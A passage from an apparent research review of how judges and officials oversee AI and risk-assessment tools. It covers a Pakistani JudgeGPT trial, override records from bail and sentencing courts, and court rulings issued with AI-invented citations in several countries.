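The most noticed result is a 6.3 percent rise in resolved cases. Mehmood and colleagues obtained it by comparing districts according to the share of their judges who were among the first 487 to receive the tool and targeted training. They did not compare the three arms because court statistics were available only by district and only up to the end of 2024, before the control group and the generic arm had started. They estimate that a district at the median, where about 20 percent of judges were in the first group, resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have with none. Since the first group received both the tool and the training, this estimate cannot separate their effects.

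The effect is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet trained judges sent the chatbot only about 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, or five a week. A gain that large from such light use needs strong evidence, though a few well-chosen prompts may save a judge a great deal of time.

The evidence has weaknesses. Judges were chosen at random to receive the tool, but only from those who had volunteered for the programme, so a district's share also depended on how many of its judges signed up. The researchers found no significant differences between high-share and low-share districts beforehand, which lessens this concern. The court statistics are also volatile. Pakistan's trial courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024. The paper's summary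 of its data also lists a maximum "share" of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. Mehmood and colleagues do not explain this figure, and it could distort the estimate if it entered the calculation.

The estimate stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region, and when they use the number of trained judges instead of the share, although that second estimate is less certain. The programme seems fairly likely to have helped courts resolve more cases, but the size of the effect is less certain than the precise figure of 6.3 percent suggests.

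### Appeals and writing quality

A court could resolve cases faster by deciding them badly, so Mehmood and colleagues checked how often parties appealed to another judge within the trial courts. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. There was no sign of a surge in appeals in districts with more trained judges. The rate there fell by less than 1 percent at median exposure, and the fall was only marginally significant.

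Appeals are a weak test of whether judges catch AI errors, though. A party has to notice the error and be able to afford to contest it, and both sides may overlook a subtle mistake in a well-written ruling. The statistics also end about nine months after the first judges got access. The researchers expect that it may take several years to learn whether higher courts will reverse more of these rulings.

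The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through their courses. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the programme, without labels showing which was which. It chose the later one in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group. This gain is statistically weak, and one of the paper's tests could not rule out zero effect. Opinions did not become significantly longer or harder to read, and the researchers found no clear change in gender or religious bias.

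When two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the pairs of opinions, they agreed with the language model's grading 71 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent). But the lawyers and the model saw only the two opinions in each pair. They could assess whether an opinion was clear and well reasoned, but not whether its account of the evidence matched the case file, so a fluent draft that left out a witness might have scored well.

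### What judges asked the chatbot

The chat logs are the most revealing part of the trial for human oversight, because they show what judges actually delegated. Mehmood and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations of 805 judges by what the judge seemed to want:

| Purpose | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Information about the law, without the facts of a case | 55% |
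| Substantive delegation | 18% |
| A task that the judge had fully specified | 17% |
| Feedback on the judge's own work | 4% |
| Unclear | 2% |

*The published averages do not quite add up to 100 percent.*

"Substantive delegation" means the judge supplied little more than the facts and asked the chatbot to choose the outcome, produce the reasons or write the ruling. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end. Another asked whether a defendant in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. In a separate classification by task, about 8 percent of the average judge's conversations included requests like these for help with the outcome of a particular case.

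Close to a fifth is a high share for courts where AI is only supposed to assist. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and preserve human oversight when they use it. Many of these requests would presumably not meet Brazil's condition for low-risk drafting tools, and Quebec's guidelines would advise against nearly all of them.

However, the logs do not show that judges let the chatbot decide, because the classification used only the judges' prompts, not the chatbot's replies or the rulings that followed. A judge who settled on an outcome and then asked the chatbot for a second opinion, which is roughly how Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI, would be counted as delegating substantively. So would a judge who pasted the chatbot's reply into an order.

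Even so, an auditor can learn far more from prompts than from Brazil's compulsory log, such as whether a judge asked for help with grammar or with the verdict. A serious objection to such audits is that prompts can expose a judge's private deliberations, and court administrators could use them to put pressure on individual judges, as supervisors can with FaXin's alerts in China. Giving administrators only totals for a whole court would avoid most of this danger. The Pakistani researchers mainly published averages across all the judges, but they also printed examples of prompts with identifying details removed.

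### What targeted training changed

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken the targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Those with access but only generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. However, the share of registered users who logged in during the month fell from three-quarters in March 2024 to about a fifth in January 2026.

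The course also changed what judges used the tool for. A larger share of their requests involved improving their own text or summarising documents, and a smaller share were open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. Trained judges were also more likely to decide the substance themselves and ask JudgeGPT only to carry out what they had decided. This is more encouraging than the thin laboratory evidence on training, and it suggests that teaching judges which tasks not to give a chatbot may be easier than teaching them to spot its mistakes.

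The number of risky requests can rise even when their share falls. Trained judges sent more than four times as many prompts, so the share of open legal questions would have had to fall by more than three-quarters to keep the number of these questions from rising. A court that wants to limit its exposure to hallucinations should track both the number and the share of risky requests.

The trial did not measure whether judges caught JudgeGPT's wrong answers. Judges with the tool did not report spending more time on legal research, so if they also resolved more cases, they had less time to work on each one and check the tool's answers. The time saved may have come from typing and grammar or from less checking. According to the paper's ethics appendix, access without targeted training could lower the quality of opinions, although the main results do not show a decline.

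The researchers may already have much of the data needed to estimate how often working judges catch the AI's errors. The platform stored the conversations, and many of the same judges submitted opinions. Someone could sample the AI's replies, identify those that cite a non-existent case or misstate a holding, and check how often the error appears in the judge's later opinion. This would miss cases where the judge never submitted the ruling, but it would give a first estimate.

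### When the machine checks the paperwork

The default judgment assistant in Los Angeles has not yet had a field trial. Worledge and colleagues tested it with law students, who caught more defects with it than without it. The researchers are now planning a year-long study at the court. The assistant belongs beside the other two because it helps people find errors in a creditor's work, reversing the usual arrangement in which people check a machine's work.

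The court needs such help. It receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have blocked the judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent needed corrected papers. From this they estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand erroneous default judgments a year. All 188 cases had passed human review without AI, so procedures that sound careful had still missed these errors.

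For each legal requirement, the assistant retrieves the most relevant pages of the file and uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out the passages that matter. It searches for each passage in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a recommendation with links to the remaining passages. This largely stops invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, though the model can still overlook the right page or misread a genuine one.

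The researchers also tested whether a defendant's name affected the results. They made eight versions of each of 155 cases, replacing the names with ones that people tend to associate with a particular race and gender. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. System-level supervision can add tests like this one.

Reversing the roles changes which machine errors matter most. If the assistant wrongly flags a sound file, an attorney can follow the link and dismiss the warning, though this takes time and some attorneys will get it wrong. Even with the assistant, 43 percent of the law students' objections about the date of last payment were mistaken, and a creditor would have had to answer them. But somebody at least sees a false alarm. If the assistant fails to flag a bad file, a busy attorney may take the lack of a warning as a reason not to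 look, and the defendant is unlikely to notice the problem either, since defendants in these cases rarely respond.

Suppose that 4 percent of 30,000 requests, or 1,200, have a defect that should block the judgment, and that the assistant flags 80 percent of those (an invented figure). If attorneys read only the flagged files and make no mistakes, they stop 960 bad judgments and the other 240 go through. That would be a large improvement on the current system, since the court had rejected none of the requests with such defects in the researchers' random sample. But the 240 people affected would lose the brief human attention that their files get now.

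The court could track missed defects by having attorneys fully review a random sample of unflagged files. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain two or three missed defects on average, enough to show a problem but not to measure it precisely. The planned study would be a good place to try this, especially since Worledge and colleagues expect that people's reliance on the assistant may change over months of use.

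Judges could also use AI this way on their own rulings, by writing a draft and then asking what they had missed. They would decide before seeing any output, but could still abandon a correct view after reading a bad criticism. Few judges seem to work like this so far. In Pakistan, requests for feedback on a judge's own work made up only 4 percent of the average judge's conversations, and conversations that left the substance to the chatbot were more than four times as common.

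## Override records from deployed systems

Agencies that use risk scores often record both the tool's recommendation and the final decision, so researchers can count how often people override the tool in daily work. Researchers have a harder time finding out whether those overrides were right, especially when the defendant stayed in jail.

### Testing overrides in a bail court

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool rated each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and separately for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases, and some form of release for everyone else.

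Judges overrode 18 percent of the tool's recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain. Because the tool recommended release far more often, roughly half of all overrides were harsher than its advice.

The law there lets bail judges consider only whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, which gives researchers a fairly clear measure of a mistake. Cases also go to whichever judge is on shift, so defendants are assigned to judges largely by chance.

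Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues look at how many of those 80 then miss court or face a new arrest, which they call misconduct. They compare this with an estimate of what would have happened if the court had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the tool at the same release rate

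A positive result means the judge chose worse than the tool. The comparison holds the release rate fixed so it does not penalise judges for being lenient or strict. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends, but follows its ranking, gets a result of zero.

The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants the tool would have released, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Random assignment helps to estimate this because judges on similar shifts see a similar mix of defendants, and some judges release almost everyone with a low score. What those defendants go on to do indicates the risk of low-scoring defendants in general, including the ones a stricter judge would have detained. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent. Without random assignment, they could have said only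 that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

With it, they estimate that 90 percent did worse. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges even did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the judges had released everybody. (The total number of incidents would still have risen, because more people would have been free.)

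The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues kept both figures in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* article. Ten percent of 62 judges is only about six people, and the margin of error is wide, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about a fifth. But the differences between judges do not seem to be just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

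Judges might have had other aims, such as preventing serious crimes rather than missed court dates, so the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. By that measure, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The share was at least 74 percent in every group they examined when they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

These results look much worse for human review than the Dane County trial, where the judge did about as well as the tool or better. Part of the difference may come from how each study defines an error. Much of the Dane County tool's disadvantage came from recommending cash bail too often, while this comparison removes differences in harshness. The mid-Atlantic judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, so the judges had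 little chance to learn anything from the defendant that the report left out.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which judges beat the tool. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges who very probably did worse than the tool with the rest, who had a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the groups apart, although the first raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 percentage points and the second lowered it by 1.5.

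Experience, sex, race, party and a background as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with so few judges this is weak evidence.

The groups differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong indicator of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision, or treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

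The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had granted the release.

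Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts to consider, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. This is plausible, but the study did not test training, and the better judges may differ in ways that a course cannot teach. Limiting overrides to the best judges would be harder still. It would threaten judicial independence, and even three and a half years of data were not enough to identify those judges reliably.

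### Departures that may not be mistakes

Sentencing records are harder to interpret because judges may pursue several aims at once. Virginia introduced a risk tool statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the tool recommended diversion, meaning probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that judges followed this advice in only 44 percent of cases.

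Judges could freely reject a recommendation for diversion, since the ordinary sentence also complied with the state's guidelines. They generally had to give a written reason to grant diversion to someone above the cutoff, and they granted it in 16 percent of those cases. This requirement may account for some of the difference between the two groups, although defendants above the cutoff also had higher risk scores.

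The clearest pattern was by age, with judges 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Judges were also more lenient toward women and unemployed defendants. Above the cutoff, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than comparable white defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score to see whether judges were correcting the tool's predictions. Their score did not predict who received departures, so there is no sign that judges were spotting risks the tool had missed. Judges' leniency towards young defendants looks deliberate. Virginia's tool added 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for five or more previous spells in adult jail or prison. Youth predicts reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because young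 people are less mature and arguably less to blame.

Whether these overrides were errors therefore depends on the purpose of the sentence. If the only aim is to prevent crime, judges often released the wrong people. If blame matters too, the judges were considering something that the law values and the tool left out. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation found that if judges had always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the actual rise of about four. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall.

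A tool that omits race but counts age can still produce different scores by race, because Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite *Code is law*, a study of COMPAS by Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025), for this age difference. Leniency towards young defendants might offset some of the effect, but in Virginia the racial pattern of other overrides worked in the opposite direction. In the courts where the tool seemed to have most influence, sentences for Black defendants became about 17 percent longer relative to those for white defendants.

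The tool's influence also faded. In its first two years, defendants just below the cutoff received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those just above it. This gap soon shrank, and in most later years Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50 percent to 35–40 percent. Training and novelty may have encouraged early use, or judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful. One Virginia judge compared using the scores to going to psychics.

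Because judges' response to the tool faded, a single evaluation could be misleading. A study of the first two years would have found that judges responded strongly to the tool, but five years later they barely did. Audits that check only the software would miss this change, since the tool had not become less accurate.

### Advice that shares the blame

Kentucky judges already received risk scores when a 2011 law added a recommendation against money bail, so researchers can use court records to separate the effects of the two. Lenient decisions rose 50 percent after the law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, explains that this rise is an upper limit on the recommendation's effect, because the law also told judges to consider the scores, which some had apparently been ignoring.

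To estimate how often judges had already used the risk labels, Albright compared decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides, so any jump in decisions must come from the label. The result suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

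A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had no pending cases, convictions or other risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from the score about these defendants, who were obviously low-risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. The recommendation should have had little effect here if it mattered only as information about risk, so the rise supports Albright's explanation that judges followed the recommendation because it let them share the blame.

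Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have worked in a similar way. It could only recommend harsher sentences, by raising the upper limit of the sentencing range for people with high scores. But after Virginia introduced it, average sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a score that had not triggered a warning. Several judges they interviewed worried more about releasing someone who then reoffended than about imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended.

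The tool made no recommendation in the cases without a warning, so an override log would show nothing that the judge accepted or rejected, even though the missing warning apparently affected the sentence. Any AI system that flags problems for judges could have the same effect.

Shared blame does not benefit all defendants equally. An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2023), found that the lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) describes 2019 work on the same reform that gives two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the advice more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

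### When the machine was known to be wrong

None of these studies could identify individual wrong outputs, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to do so there. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on welfare, criminal justice and health service records. If the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

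After launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, mainly because database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, as if a family had no relevant history. The researchers could recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen.

In the first paper on the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed this with a more robust analysis. Workers were not simply ignoring the tool, since their decisions had moved closer to its advice after its introduction. They followed it more when it was right than when it was wrong, as good case-level review requires.

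Workers were especially good at avoiding the dangerous error of dropping a case because its score was too low. They did somewhat worse when closing a case required a supervisor's approval, and were slightly inclined to follow a wrong score in those cases. Perhaps they found the high score persuasive, or opening an investigation was easier than asking for permission not to.

This is probably the best evidence from daily use that people can catch a machine's errors, but the conditions were favourable. Workers had heard the caller's account and, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, could still see the correct family history in the data system. A score too low for a family with a long record would have stood out. Many of the errors were also mild, and a score counted as wrong only if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, which could itself be a poor guide to what would happen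 to the child.

Judges in Maryland faced a similar situation without AI when the state's sentencing recommendations sometimes contained human calculation errors, which Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied in 2012. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges passed lighter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The judges therefore seem to have caught mostly the errors that made recommendations too harsh. An average catch rate would hide this, so a court would need separate rates for outputs that are too harsh and too lenient.

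### Systems that people rarely override

*Risk Assessment as Policy* examines the tool that advises US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers on whether to detain or release people. Officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. The article suggests that this may reflect their lack of independence, since they work for the agency that designed the tool.

| System | The tool's advice | Share overridden |
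|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Detain | 54% |
| Virginia sentencing | Diversion | 56% |
| Virginia sentencing | No diversion | 16% |
| VioGén, Spanish police | Risk of domestic violence | 5% |
| ICE | Detain | Almost none |

*The Virginia figures come from the 2019 paper. Risk Assessment as Policy gives 57 and 27 percent for the same state.*

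Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people, in which some managers forbade overrides, belongs near the bottom of this table. All of these systems formally allowed overrides, so formal authority cannot explain why judges overrode so much more often than police officers, immigration officers and employment advisers did. Job security and professional status probably matter, as does whether a supervisor will ask for an explanation.

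Because officers almost always agree with the recommendation, whoever writes it largely makes the decision. Albright describes a 2024 study by Hausman in which ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. The underlying predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole drop. Still, a change to software settings can apparently alter detention policy without any officer deciding to be stricter. Overseeing the whole system would therefore have to include reviewing changes to the recommendations as well as their accuracy.

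### Decisions missing from the log

Override records usually begin when the recommendation reaches the decision-maker, but people may have changed it before then. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the US, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail and calculate the score. If they disagree with the resulting recommendation, they can override it and give the court a written reason. Many officers also admitted to adjusting the inputs or outputs informally, sometimes without leaving a digital trace.

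Some inputs leave room for the officer's judgment. Virginia's pretrial tool counts defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer was willing to include undeclared work because he or she cared whether the job gave the person's week some structure. Another officer might reasonably exclude it, and the same defendant would get a different score. The judge sees only the result. If an officer quietly corrects a score and the judge then follows it, the log records the judge as agreeing with the tool, even though the officer has already intervened.

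Some defendants never get a score, so their cases do not appear in any override share. Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. Judges may then take the missing score as a refusal to cooperate.

Even a complete log may attribute an override to the wrong person. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, pretrial officers advised overriding the tool in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who agreed was following the officer's advice. In Virginia's felony courts, most convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before a judge approves it, so a prosecutor may have proposed what looks like a judge's override.

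The outcomes in these records are imperfect too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes never reach the police, and that rearrests depend partly on how much policing an area gets. Missed court dates are more reliable, because the court itself records them. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so differences in policing are unlikely to explain why most judges did worse than the tool.

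### From risk scores to drafts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on risk tools. They cite the high override rates, the lack of a measurable effect on errors in Dane County and the declining influence of Virginia's tool. They think this should ease fears of automation bias, though they call for more research on how judges' behaviour changes over time.

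Their conclusion reasonably describes how often judges defer to these tools, but it is less reassuring about the quality of review. The mid-Atlantic judges often overrode the tool and mostly made things worse, which is a problem of false overrides. Kentucky's judges responded strongly once a recommendation could shield them from blame. The evidence is also limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in incarceration after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all the research comes from the US.

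The review excludes legal research and document generation tools, so its finding may not apply to the systems that courts are now adopting. Judges will probably rely more on a draft ruling than on a score. Rejecting a score takes no more work than accepting it, whereas rejecting a draft can mean writing several pages. A judge who requests a draft also presumably hopes to use it, while courts or legislatures usually impose risk scores even on judges who distrust the scores.

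Reviewers of AI-drafted rulings may also lose their main advantage. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could check the score against the family's records, and the better bail judges apparently made good use of facts the tool ignored. The facts that would expose an error in a draft ruling are often in the case file, and the AI may have processed more of that file than the reviewer has.

The risk of blame may have the opposite effect. Kentucky's judges could point to a recommendation that the legislature had endorsed. A judge who signs a ruling with an invented precedent has no such excuse, and anyone can discover the mistake. This gives judges a strong reason to check citations but a weaker one to look for arguments that the draft left out, since an omission may never embarrass anyone.

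Override records for drafting tools would need a different design from those for bail tools, because a bail judge either follows the advice or does not, while a judge can change a draft in many small ways. Software could compare the AI's draft with the signed ruling, but the amount of editing would be a poor measure of review. By that measure, a judge who polished every sentence but kept a misread precedent would seem more careful than one who changed only "granted" to "denied". To learn whether judges catch errors, someone would have to sort the changes into style, facts, law and outcome, and then check a sample of the passages the judges left unchanged.

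## Court rulings issued with AI errors

Some AI errors go unnoticed in a judge's chambers and end up in an issued ruling. A few of these cases are documented well enough to show who used the tool, which checks existed and who noticed the mistake. Two American rulings from the summer of 2025 have the fullest accounts because a senator asked both judges to explain in writing what had happened.

### Two American drafts that skipped review

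On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked state laws on diversity, equity and inclusion. The order referred to parties, allegations and quotes unrelated to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check. This draft went onto the docket, the court's official record of the case, without any review. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

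In the New Jersey case, Judge Julien Neals refused on 30 June 2025 to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. According to Grassley (2025), the senator who questioned both judges, the company's lawyers sent the court a list of errors in the opinion on 22 July. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had apparently never made, credited quotes to decisions that did not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July.

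Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Both the chambers and the law school prohibited this, but the chambers had announced its ban only orally. Here too, the draft reached the docket without the usual review.

The two letters describe this failure in almost identical sentences, so they are hardly independent accounts. Neither explains how an unreviewed draft got onto the docket or whether the judge had read it. If the letters are accurate, the weakness was that a ruling could be issued before anyone had completed the checks. We can learn little from these cases about how well reviewers in those chambers catch AI errors, because nobody reviewed the drafts.

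Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently. Staff also print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printouts should expose invented precedents, but not parties or allegations that don't belong in the case. Someone has to check those against the court file. Neals put the ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review procedure. An intern who ignored a spoken ban might also ignore a written one, so the stronger review is probably the more useful change. Neither letter mentions a technical block to keep unreviewed drafts off the docket.

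The federal courts had no common guidance on AI when these rulings came out. Their administrative office issued interim suggestions on 31 July 2025, one of which was that users consider whether to disclose AI use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

### A chatbot's sentence in an Argentine conviction

In June 2025 a criminal judge in Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence had objected to the two main pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The judge rejected both objections in section IV of the ruling. A chatbot had evidently written the sentence just above that section: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

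The province had adopted rules on generative AI two months earlier. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) require trained professionals to review every AI result before it enters a case and forbid anyone to delegate a judicial decision to a machine.

In October 2025, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction on its own initiative in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* after finding a stray sentence in the ruling that revealed the judge had used a chatbot. The defence had appealed on other grounds, and the appeal judges found the sentence while checking how the judge had answered the objections. According to the lead opinion, the judge had supervised the chatbot poorly or not at all, and had apparently given it the names of people in the case. The ruling did not disclose the use of AI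 or the instructions given, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace the judge's reasoning. The opinion adds that the appeal judges would never have discovered the use of AI without the stray sentence.

The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment five months later, on 13 March 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that appeal judges review the reasons stated in a ruling, not the judge's private deliberation or the tools used in it. Judges have a professional duty to follow the AI rules, but a breach does not void a ruling unless it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The court sent the defence's original appeal to a new panel.

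The higher court's reasoning has some merit, because the annulment was not based on any invented law or evidence in section IV. The word "re-edited" is also consistent with a judge writing the section and asking a chatbot to polish it. But the decision makes the duty to supervise AI hard to enforce on appeal. A defendant must show that the use of AI caused harm, but the best evidence, the judge's exchange with the chatbot, is secret as part of the deliberation.

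### Invented law in Johannesburg and Quebec

In Johannesburg, a divorced father wanted to move his two children out of their private school. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, ruled against him. In March 2026 the same judge ordered that the children stay at the school while the father appealed.

Shortly before a hearing on 12 May, the father's lawyers gave the appeal court a list of faulty citations in the March judgment. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) sets out twelve. Most give a wrong reference for a real case or attribute a quotation to the wrong case. The March judgment also cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a law librarian and a court researcher confirmed it. The judgment had credited some of the faulty references to the mother's barrister, who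 had not supplied them.

All three appeal judges upheld the order, but the court did not rule on delegation to AI. Two of the judges expressly declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Opperman added that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, this would have violated the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. Acting judges in Johannesburg already receive a warning not to rely on AI for citations, so if AI did invent the case, the warning did not prevent the error.

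In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. According to *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine National, the defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada rulings that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, and it is unclear who drafted the passages or what checks the court had. Quebec's courts announced their joint guidelines for judges in September 2026.

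### What happens to the ruling

Courts disagree about what to do with a ruling that relies on invented law. India's Supreme Court takes the strictest position. In a July 2026 judgment that Opperman quotes, it set aside a company tribunal's decision that an appellate tribunal had already confirmed. It held that any decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the precedents affected the outcome directly or indirectly.

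The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check every citation and losing parties a strong reason to look for a fake one. But it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Applied in the Johannesburg case, it would have voided the order, and the children might have had to change schools mid-year because of a judge's mistake. Opperman instead decided the question again using real cases and reached the same result. This approach seems better because it corrects the law without cancelling a sound outcome, but it works only if somebody appeals and the appeal court can decide the question afresh.

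Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award, a private ruling that had dismissed a claim for millions against a public health body. The losing side showed that many of the court decisions and legal sources cited in the award did not exist, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court annulled the award because relying on invented authorities had undermined the integrity of the process. The court did not have to decide whether using AI is itself a ground for annulment.

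In Cali, Colombia, a man was on trial for sexual offences against a child when the defence found a draft conviction in the digital case file, with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft showed signs of AI use and that the Supreme Court upheld the man's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The draft suggested that the judge had decided the case before hearing the closing arguments, which would have raised much the same concern if a person had written all of it.

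The two American judges withdrew their rulings. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. In a footnote, he wrote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", without mentioning AI. Wingate removed the faulty order from public view and at first called the errors "clerical". Both judges reasonably wanted to stop people from citing the drafts, but withdrawing a ruling without explaining what went wrong makes the errors harder to study. The judges' explanations became public only after Grassley asked for them.

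### Discipline and lawsuits

Wingate and Neals both wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the clerk and the intern, but neither said what it was. In Argentina, La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that the judge would face an investigation.

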